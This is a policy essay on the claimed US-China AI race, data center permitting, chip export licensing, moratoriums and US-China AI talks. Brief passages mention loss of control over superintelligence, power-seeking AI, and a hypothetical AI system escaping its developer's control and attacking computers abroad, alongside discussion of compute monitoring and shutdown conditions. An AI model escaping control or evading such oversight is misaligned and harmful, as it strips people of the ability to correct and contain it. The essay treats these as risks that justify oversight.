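Even if China is not racing to superintelligence now, American officials could prompt it to start. If they announce a race, build faster and cut off China's supply of chips, Chinese officials might invest heavily in their own AI industry because they conclude that the United States means to dominate China. Americans could then cite this spending as proof that China was racing all along.

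Whether this happens depends on what each side wants. Suppose China assigns a value of 3 to both countries holding back, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both racing, and 0 to only the United States racing. Racing alone is worth less than shared restraint because it makes an accident more likely. If China puts the chance of American restraint at *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. A speech in Washington that lowered China's estimate of *p* from 60% to 40% would start a race, even though China's aims had not changed.

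Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4 to China. China then does better by racing whatever the United States does, and nothing an American president says can change that. The fear of a self-fulfilling race depends on the first case, while people who think China is already determined to win have something like this second case in mind.

There is good evidence that Chinese policy has responded to American actions. The United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. The 2026 five-year plan was China's first since then (DigiChina, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026), and self-reliance is one of its main themes. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which US controls lead to Chinese retaliation and then to harsher controls. DigiChina adds that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades, so the controls probably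 strengthened an existing policy.

The evidence that China has responded to American statements is much thinner. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening words about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the claim could plausibly do harm in this way without changing any official plan. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan University professor, told a Chinese news site that the last three US administrations had all treated China as the main competitor in AI. Chinese experts are evidently following American statements, but this does not mean that their government has changed course.

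The timing mostly suggests that Trump's Action Plan did not have a strong effect on China's AI push. The 2017 plan, the AI+ program and the projection of 2 trillion yuan all came before it. China's first explicit mention of AGI in a five-year plan came afterwards, as did much of the talk about self-improving AI. The success of American models could explain both, since Chinese developers have commercial reasons to copy whatever works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

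The 2017 plan also helped start American talk of a race, so neither country's claims alone began the cycle. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if that talk takes hold. Their fear is reasonable, particularly while the two governments are discussing joint guardrails for AI, but China has not clearly reacted this way yet.

### Grading the claims

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
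|---|---|---|
| China wants to lead the world in AI | Well supported | This has been official policy since 2017, with most emphasis on wide use |
| China wants to stop depending on American chips | Well supported | It restricted imports of chips that its own developers could have used |
| The Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence | Unsupported | Public plans barely mention AGI, though a secret program is possible |
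| Leading Chinese companies want to build AGI | Well supported | Several of their leaders have declared this aim |
| China seeks a military advantage from AI | Partly supported | The motive is plausible, but little public evidence shows the scale of the effort |
| Chinese models are only months behind | Partly supported | Several comparisons from the first half of 2026 point this way, but they cover only released models |
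| China is close behind in AI computing power | Unsupported | The United States had at least three times as much in 2025 |
| China adds electricity much faster | Well supported | It added more than eight times as much capacity in 2024 |
| American pressure has made China compete harder | Partly supported | Chip controls strengthened the drive for self-reliance, but speeches have had no clear effect |

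## Would faster approvals protect a US lead?

Suppose China is racing and is only months behind. It still does not follow that the United States should shorten environmental reviews or take decisions away from county boards. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The country with more computing power keeps the lead.
2. The speed of construction limits how much computing power the United States has.
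3. Regulation limits the speed of construction.
4. The rules that the government removes are the ones that cause the delay.
5. The security gained is worth more than the harm done.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it can be unlikely to hold even if each premise is likely. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

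### Does more computing power keep a country ahead?

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an estimate that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. The United States also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Yet the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. One reason is that the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years.

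Such votes do not measure how many users a country can serve or how many experiments it can run. Chips could also matter far more if AI takes over much of the research on better AI, so the first premise may become truer with time. But a country with several times its rival's computing power is unlikely to lose its lead because some data center campuses open a few months late.

### What delays data centers

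Many data centers open late. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, counted 140 projects due in 2026 and expected 30 to 50% of them to miss their dates (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their dates (Semafor, *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages*, 2026).

The delays may reduce computing power by less than these figures suggest. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that most late projects were never realistic, because their developers had no financing, equipment orders or grid agreement. In Texas, for example, large customers had requested more than 410 gigawatts by April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand. The three analysts work for SemiAnalysis, which tracks construction through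 local filings and satellite images. Over six months, its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%.

SemiAnalysis's stable forecast suggests that the companies with the most computing power are building roughly on schedule. Approvals could still be slowing construction, since the analysts may have allowed for slow approvals from the start. SemiAnalysis also sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to criticize its competitors' figures.

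Power is the most common complaint. Respondents to the law firm Foley's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* ranked energy availability far above every other obstacle, and Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* attributes most missed dates at otherwise viable AI campuses to grid queues. A builder told Construction Owners that sites usually fail because of "power, permitting or labor, and sometimes all three". Permitting here includes county and state permits, which federal deregulation mostly doesn't affect.

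| Cause of delay | Example | Would less federal environmental review help? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utilities cannot promise a date for power | Only if a new line needs federal approval |
| Gas turbines | Mitsubishi Power has sold out through 2028 (Foley) | No |
| Electrical equipment | A finished building cannot switch on without it (Construction Owners) | No |
| Labor | Data center power plants compete with oil and pipeline companies for engineers (Foley) | No |
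| Chips | Problems with a new Nvidia design forced changes at a Texas site (Knuhtsen and colleagues) | No |
| Inexperience | A New Jersey developer planned a first phase in 4 months and needed 10 or 11 (Knuhtsen and colleagues) | No |
| Finance | 63% of respondents expected a market correction before 2030 (Foley) | Very little |
| Local opposition | Counties refuse to rezone land | No, unless the project moves to federal land |
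| Federal review | A pipeline review delayed a campus in New Mexico (Knuhtsen and colleagues) | Yes |

Local opposition may now matter more than it did when Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026, before New York's statewide pause and the November votes. They found that opposition often stopped projects that were still being planned but rarely slowed those already under construction. The moratoriums they examined were mostly in places with few planned data centers, such as Maine, which had less than 5 megawatts.

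### A one-year review and a three-year wait for turbines

If the government drops a review, the time a developer saves depends on what else the developer is waiting for. Suppose the hypothetical Virginia campus needs a one-year federal review and gas turbines that take three years to arrive. If the developer orders the turbines on the day the review starts, the campus will have power after three years, the same as it would without the review.

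Now suppose the developer's bank won't pay for turbines until the campus has its permit. The wait for turbines then starts only after the review, so the two waits add up to four years, and eliminating the review saves a full year.

Construction can change the answer too. Assume that the building takes 1.5 years, that work cannot start before approval, and that the turbines need no time to install. If the developer orders the turbines at the start, the total time is the longer of two paths:

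time to power = max(review + construction, turbine delivery)

If the developer orders the equipment after approval, the total time is the review time plus the time for construction or delivery, whichever takes longer. The table compares a one-year review with a 2.2-year review, the median for environmental impact statements that agencies finished in 2024.

| Length of review | Turbine order | Time with review | Time without review | Time saved |
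|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | At the start | 3 years | 3 years | None |
| 2.2 years | At the start | 3.7 years | 3 years | 0.7 years |
| 1 year | After approval | 4 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 2.2 years | After approval | 5.2 years | 3 years | 2.2 years |

Ordering turbines before a permit is granted can save as much time as abolishing the review. A rich technology company can risk the deposit. The government could help smaller developers do the same, for instance by insuring the deposit, and neighbors would still have their study and comment period. Ordering early is harder when a project needs an air permit, because regulators need to know which equipment will run. One application in New Mexico left open the choice between two turbine models, "depending on availability for purchase".

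### When federal review does set the date

Project Jupiter, a data center campus for Oracle in southern New Mexico, is the best example in favor of deregulation. The developers planned two gas power plants on the site and asked the state to limit each to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so that both would count as minor sources of pollution. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons and doubted that they could enforce the limits. They received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead, which it expected to emit about 37 tons.

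Fuel cells also need gas, and the campus depended on one new pipeline. The pipeline company asked FERC for a quick form of approval. In March, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April, FERC's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. In May, FERC opened a full review and demanded a study of other routes. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029.

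Here a federal review did control the date, as the third and fourth premises require. But a state agency had also refused the route, and the pipeline company told FERC that no workable alternative existed, so the campus might have been late even with a much faster federal review. Scrutiny of the air permits also led Oracle to replace a plan that would have emitted almost 500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year with one that would emit 37.

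The national effect depends on how common such cases are. If federal review were the last obstacle for a tenth of new capacity, and ending it saved two years each time, capacity would arrive 2.4 months earlier on average. The tenth is an invented figure and probably too high, since few data centers need a federal review.

The fourth premise is true of some of the government's measures and false of many others. Faster grid studies and new transmission lines address common causes of delay, but exempting data centers from NEPA does not.

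### Does deregulation buy security?

Even if faster approvals save time, the government still has to turn that time into security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is the most developed argument that it cannot. In the paper, Abiri identifies and rejects three assumptions behind the view that countries should give up regulation to win the race.

Abiri disputes the assumption that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread through published models, security breaches, cheaper methods and researchers who change jobs. He also disputes the assumption that oversight causes serious delay. He points to drug approval in the United States, where the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and firm deadlines. He admits that badly designed rules can be expensive and cites the bank regulations of 2010, which added more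 than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

The third assumption is that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even with few safeguards. Abiri expects it to make countries less safe, with more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Rivals would soon have the same dangerous capabilities, so each country's attempt to get ahead would put all of them at greater risk.

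The best reply to the claim that no lead can last is that computing power is much harder to copy than a model. A spy can copy a model in hours, but a rival that steals one still needs chips and a working power supply to run it at scale and to develop the next one. A short lead could also be decisive if AI speeds up AI research, an argument that Abiri attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This reply is fairly strong, but it is a weaker defense of deregulation, because it shows that computing power is valuable without showing that environmental review is what limits it.

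Abiri also writes about safety rules for AI models, not building permits, so only part of his case applies to data centers. His doubts about lasting leads apply directly. The drug example also applies, since it suggests that agencies with enough staff and fixed deadlines can be quick without lowering their standards. But permit hearings do nothing to prevent biological weapons. The harms to weigh against a faster data center are mostly local, such as dirtier air, damaged wetlands and higher bills. Residents bear them, while the supposed gain goes to the whole country. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the project. A reasonable person could accept a shorter review of a power line that serves several campuses and still refuse to let a company run dozens of turbines near a school without a permit.

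### Six months behind, or abroad

Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *America Won't Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas* (2026) that the United States has the expertise and energy to win but might not build enough data centers, because residents can block them at so many points. He contrasts this with China, where the government can take the land and water it needs. He thinks AI is advancing so fast that even a six-month lead could be decisive.

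Richards concedes that some local complaints make sense and wants to preserve local control. He doesn't explain how a country could use a six-month lead to settle the contest. By his own figure, the United States has eight times as much computing capacity as any other country. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) expresses a similar worry but recommends that officials and technology companies win public support, which would leave local consent in place.

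A more concrete danger is that companies will build data centers abroad. In 2025 Anthropic warned the White House that energy shortages might force American developers to relocate, and that authoritarian governments were already trying to attract them. Brookings reports that some countries offer plentiful energy, quick permits and large subsidies, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can also invest money from their sovereign wealth funds. Slow approvals are most likely to push training abroad, because the computers that train models can be almost anywhere, while companies often put the computers that answer users' questions near those users.

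Moving the most advanced AI training to the Gulf would create security problems. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. A host government could also demand access to data or threaten to cut off a site during a dispute, and foreign spies might find it easier to steal a model there. If American delays pushed this training to the Gulf, that could easily do more harm than shortening a wetland review at home.

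Slow US permits are only one reason to build data centers in the Gulf, where money and cheap energy are also attractive. The United States already connects data centers to power faster than most countries. The US government also has some control over building in the Gulf, because advanced American chips need an export license to go there. In May 2025, President Trump announced the agreements to build frontier data centers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An administration that considered foreign sites an unacceptable danger could have refused those deals.

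### Selling chips to China

Chip exports are a good test of how seriously officials take the first premise, that computing power decides a contest for survival. If that is true, selling chips to China is hard to justify.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier US limits, but it reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had personally lobbied Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The remark offended Chinese officials, who told companies not to buy the chip. The reversal came in the same month as the AI Action Plan, which promised to win the AI race.

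In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200, and a similar chip from AMD, in return for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had presumed it would refuse such sales, but now judges each application individually. Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and China may receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers do. An independent laboratory must also test the chips.

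By May 11, 2026, the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) published the figures in November. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

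If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the approved chips could fill 1.3 gigawatts of data centers, more than two and a half campuses like the one in Virginia. The United States would have to shorten many reviews to gain as much computing power as these licenses offered Chinese companies.

Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter before it stopped shipping them (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

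The administration has since restricted China's indirect access to American chips. On November 16, 2026, it required foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify who uses their advanced American chips, and added license requirements for sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sales of the most advanced chips to China remain illegal. The H200 policy still stands, although Nvidia is not using it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that no further limits on older chips were necessary. Some members of Congress disagree and want the power to review licenses.

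A coherent defense of the chip sales is that Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia buy less from Chinese chipmakers, American companies earn money for research, and Washington can cut off the supply in a crisis. Kessler argued that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This defense fits a contest for customers, which is how Trump's adviser David Sacks has defined the race, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that computing power is a matter of survival and that the country cannot wait for a one-year review. Officials also disagree with one another, so those who speed up permits may sincerely hold that belief while those who license chip sales do not.

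The administration's treatment of clean power is harder to defend as a way to win a race than selling chips to China, which at least brings in money and perhaps influence. In March 2026 a trade group counted 59 gigawatts of American clean energy projects running an average of 19 months late (Bloomberg Government, *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds*, 2026). Grid queues and supply shortages caused some of the delay, but the administration had also adopted policies to slow these projects and had suspended offshore wind farms.

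## What faster approval means for slowing AI development

People who argue for faster approval assume that the United States will keep wanting more AI. A future government might want less, for instance if an AI system caused a disaster or researchers found that they could not control the next one. Many experts take this possibility seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

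### What a government could restrict

A government could slow the construction of data centers, limit how companies use the computing power they already have, or stop them from training or releasing particular models.

| Restriction | What the government would need | What faster approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slower construction | Power to refuse permits, grid connections or public support | Officials and neighbors have fewer chances to refuse |
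| Less use of existing computing power | Knowledge of who runs what, and authority to set limits | Little in law, but there are more computers to watch |
| No training or release of a particular model | Tests of the model, and authority to stop it | Almost nothing |

Permits mainly affect construction, so restricting them is a slow and blunt way to restrain AI. A data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a freeze on new permits would hardly reduce computing power for the first year or so, while companies finished the sites they had already started. Companies could also put better chips in old buildings, or move computers from serving customers to research. If a company uses 60% of its computing power for customers and 40% for research, moving a third of the customers' share to research would increase its research computing by half.

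Better methods would weaken the freeze further, because developers' effective computing power also depends on how efficiently they use their machines:

effective computing power = physical computing power × efficiency

If both factors double every year, effective computing power quadruples each year. If the physical amount were frozen, effective computing power would still double each year. These rates are invented, but AI would very probably keep improving under a freeze, only more slowly.

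To limit the use of existing computers, the government has to know what companies are doing with them. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a national-security law from 1950, to require developers to report their largest training runs. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

The electricity grid is a cruder means of control. Energy Secretary Chris Wright wanted faster connections for data centers that agree to use less power during shortages. A grid operator that can cut off a data center during a shortage could physically do so for other reasons, although it would need new legal authority. Data centers with their own power plants would not be subject to this control, and several of the government's measures make such plants easier to build.

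### Why a faster build-out could be hard to undo

The best-documented obstacle to slowing AI development is the protection for existing permits in the December 2026 permitting law. This protection was a priority for Democrats and renewable energy groups, according to *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (Geman, 2026). It could also hinder a later government that wanted to stop a data center because of its AI. But the protection matters little for a campus that needed no federal permit, and agencies still have to work out how to apply the law.

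Money already spent on data centers also makes AI development harder to slow. A hypothetical $15 billion campus earns $3 billion a year in revenue and costs $1 billion a year to run. If a new safety rule cut its revenue to $2 billion, the annual return would be less than 7%, so a developer paying 8% interest would probably not build it. An owner who had already built the campus would keep it running, because it would still bring in $1 billion a year more than it costs to operate, and would have a strong reason to lobby against the rule.

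The sums at stake are large, and Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus means the chipmaker could lose money if OpenAI cannot pay. *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion piece by Nathan Leamer of the advocacy group Build American AI, attributes 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025 to data center investment. That figure exaggerates the country's dependence, since much of the equipment is imported and imports do not add to US output. The claim that investors would block a slowdown is still conjecture. Heavy debt could also cause a slowdown if lenders lost confidence and stopped financing new sites.

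Long power contracts could have a similar effect. Microsoft's agreement to buy electricity from the Three Mile Island reactor runs for 20 years, and utilities usually recover the cost of new lines over decades. If the government closed a campus early, other customers might have to pay for the equipment that served it, so even households that disliked the data center could oppose the closure. The new requirement that data centers pay for grid upgrades may reduce this problem. Any effect of these contracts on a future decision about AI is a guess.

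There is evidence that some local governments depend on revenue from data centers. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found that data centers provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities with mature data center markets. A county that pays its teachers with this money would probably resist a national slowdown in AI development. Most counties don't have this income yet, and many have voted against data centers.

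Agencies can also lose the staff they would need to restrain AI. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. By their account, this meant dismissing most federal employees who worked on AI. Permitting offices could lose staff too, though this is only a conjecture. Agencies that write fewer and shorter reviews would need fewer biologists and engineers, and new ones take years to train.

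The last obstacle is the belief that any delay helps China. Leamer writes that a moratorium "does not pause AI. It pauses American AI." In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), the former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Republican, and Kent Conrad, a Democrat, call data center bans "an existential threat to American competitiveness and national security". In securitization theory, these statements are securitizing moves against delay itself, and they are good evidence that the argument has supporters in both parties. But the argument did not persuade most local voters in November, and the Trump administration had delayed American AI models that summer.

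### How the government stopped two AI models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that sets up federal reviews of the most capable models before their release. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the order directs national-security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, then design a framework under which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. Developers who take part give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order describes participation as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement.

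Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of online users cannot easily check everyone's nationality, so a ban on foreign users can prevent it from releasing a model to anyone.

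Anthropic's models returned on July 1. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models initially only to organizations the government had vetted.

By late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded that the voluntary program was really an involuntary licensing system. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also called the program licensing in practice and noted that the public still did not know which models it covered.

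This case weakens the theory that the race claim makes restraint politically impossible. Stratfor made the usual argument against delay, warning that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win, but officials still imposed them within days and without involving building permits. However, the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and limiting a model's release does not stop its developer from training the next one.

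Export controls also work poorly on open-weight models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls help only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models at all. The government can therefore restrain Anthropic much more easily than it can restrain an American company that has already downloaded a Chinese model.

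### Would large campuses be easier to watch?

Fast approval could help regulators if it concentrates AI chips in a few very large sites. Satellites can photograph a campus the size of the one in Ohio, and a utility can measure how much power it draws. On federal land, the government is the landlord and could write inspections into the lease. Inspectors would find it much harder to watch the same chips spread across a hundred ordinary buildings.

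So far this advantage is hypothetical. Trump dropped the safety tests that Biden had required on federal sites. EPA's exemption of off-grid power plants from the acid rain program also removes emissions reports that outsiders could have used to estimate how hard a campus was running. A government that has tied its reputation to a campus, or arranged the money for its power plant, may be reluctant to shut it down.

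### Do local moratoriums slow AI or move it?

Chambliss and Conrad count more than 300 communities in 44 states with moratoriums or bans. They argue that a local ban "does not stop AI from being built" and only deprives the community of jobs and tax revenue. Their article gives no figures on where blocked projects go.

Individual cases mostly support them. The developers of Project Blue and the Boulder City data center found ways around the cities that opposed them. SemiAnalysis's forecast of construction by the largest companies barely changed in the first half of 2026, despite dozens of moratoriums.

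Moving a blocked project to another site usually takes time. If moratoriums block ten campuses and eight of them open elsewhere a year late, AI developers lose two campuses permanently and the other eight for a year. The loss grows as more places refuse projects, because developers run out of sites with power. New York's statewide pause is harder to avoid than a town's. Chambliss and Conrad write that Texas has also paused new grid connections while regulators audit the backlog, which could matter more than all the bans in Maine because so many developers want to build in Texas.

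Local moratoriums have probably caused only small delays to AI development as a whole so far. They are also a poor way to slow it, because a county cannot tell whether a data center will be used to train a dangerous model or store hospital records, and most voters who supported limits were worried about other things.

### A national moratorium

A national freeze would at least stop developers from moving to the next county. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Leamer describes as an indefinite freeze on data centers above 20 megawatts.

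The freeze's 20-megawatt threshold is low. A building of that size would hold fewer than 10,000 advanced chips if it used as much power per chip as OpenAI's site in Texas. The freeze would therefore cover many data centers that are too small to train the largest models, including some that mainly run ordinary business software. A 100-megawatt threshold would still cover the biggest new training sites and affect far fewer other businesses, although developers might then try to link several smaller sites.

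The main objection is that China would keep building. Leamer writes that China's data center capacity is on track to nearly double, to 60 gigawatts, by 2030, and that local governments there cut electricity bills by up to half for AI data centers that use Chinese chips. How soon China would catch up depends on the American lead and the speed of Chinese growth. If the United States has *R* times as much computing power and stops growing, and China's computing power doubles every *T* years, China draws level after

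time to catch up = *T* × log₂ *R*

The United States had at least three times as much AI computing power as China in 2025. If China's doubled every year during a U.S. freeze, China would catch up in about 1.6 years. If it doubled every four years, roughly as Leamer's figure for data center capacity suggests, catching up would take more than six. Better chips would shorten the second estimate, and a shortage of chips would lengthen both. The United States would probably keep its lead in computing power through a one-year freeze, but could eventually lose it if the freeze were indefinite.

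A freeze on data center construction would also leave Nvidia with chips that American developers had nowhere to install. The company would look for buyers abroad, most obviously in the Gulf states. Without tighter export limits, the moratorium could move a good deal of computing power out of the country instead of reducing the world's total. Neither Leamer nor the two senators consider that Washington could prevent this with its export controls.

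### Racing and restraint

The deeper disagreement is about whether staying ahead makes anyone safer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to the risks of losing the race, ending up in a war, and humanity losing control of the technology. The paper gives most attention to the loss of control.

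Their argument about control starts from the claim that ignoring safety makes very capable AI faster and easier to build. A country that puts enormous value on finishing first will therefore spend less time and money making AI do what people intend. Governments that race also become more secretive and cooperate less on safety research. Even a careful developer may skip safety work because it expects a careless rival to win otherwise.

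The number of competitors also matters because the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues mention this problem, known as the "unilateralist's curse". If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The risk of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can count missiles, but they cannot easily measure AI capabilities, so both sides might believe they would win a conflict. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power doing this over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

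Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and "cash in" part of that lead for extra safety work. It could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. On this view, if the United States holds back and China does not, the country with fewer scruples will set the rules.

Rendall and colleagues reply that China might not remain passive while the United States reaches superintelligence. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether such an AI would be safe. The last point is weaker since June 2026, when the administration held back two models, although it did so because of cyber and security fears.

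Aschenbrenner's argument is reasonable, but it supports fast construction only if someone is eventually willing to slow down and use up the lead. The race claim makes that difficult, because officials use it to argue for speed even when they think the country is ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that AI companies had to maintain their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

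Restraint can be partial. Holding back one model for three weeks gives up very little of a lead that lasts several months. A long freeze without any Chinese commitment is much riskier, and even people who fear a race could reasonably oppose it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, and their governments planned talks for September, the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After a second summit that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which despite its name covers the risks and benefits of AI in general, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,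 notes that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

Bessent hoped to go further at the next meeting, in Shenzhen, by having the two countries exchange standards for testing models, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). After the leaders met on November 19, he instead announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military actions on its own.

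Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remain, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

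None of the announced results of the talks limits the construction of data centers or the training or release of models. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The incident channel could still be useful if, for example, an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country. The talks also make it harder to argue that China will never discuss restraint.

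### How the two countries could check an agreement

A limit on very large new data centers would be the easiest to verify. Satellites can photograph the buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and the heat from a site suggests whether it is running. But a campus looks much the same from above whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. To tell the difference, the two countries would need inspectors on site or chips that keep a trustworthy record of their work, and either could expose commercial and military secrets.

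Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI could be verified and whether governments would accept the monitoring it required. They add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting data centers would then not be enough to verify a moratorium. China's plan to link many scattered data centers could make its computing power harder to inspect than a few American campuses, although such a network is less suitable for training the largest models.

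The history of nuclear weapons is not very encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Smaller steps worked better. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States later shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because neither country wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. They recommend sharing AI safety methods for the same reason, and bringing Chinese experts into existing international AI safety forums. This would not slow AI down, but it doesn't depend on trust or inspections, and the United States could start alone.

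### Conditions attached to fast approval

The United States could also attach conditions to faster approval of data centers. A developer that wanted federal land, a quick permit or a government-backed loan might have to report its largest training runs, admit inspectors, let the government test its models before release, and show that it can shut down a training run quickly.

Developers would often have good reason to accept safety conditions in exchange for faster approval. A company that has borrowed $15 billion at 8% pays $1.2 billion in interest for each year its campus stands idle, so it could spend several hundred million dollars on the conditions and still profit from opening a year sooner. Because these conditions need not stop construction, they are easier to reconcile with the claim of an AI race with China than a moratorium is, as Biden's 2025 order showed.

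A developer can avoid the conditions by refusing the help. Most data centers need little from the federal government, and companies with plenty of cash could most easily decline. Conditions that were too strict might mainly burden smaller developers. A law that applied to every large training run, wherever it took place, would avoid this problem.

If the permitting law protects existing permits as strongly as its critics fear, officials will have to attach any conditions before they approve a project. Geman expects lobbying over how agencies carry out the law, including the rules on data center payments for grid services. Those rules concern electricity costs, so conditions on AI safety have no obvious place in them.

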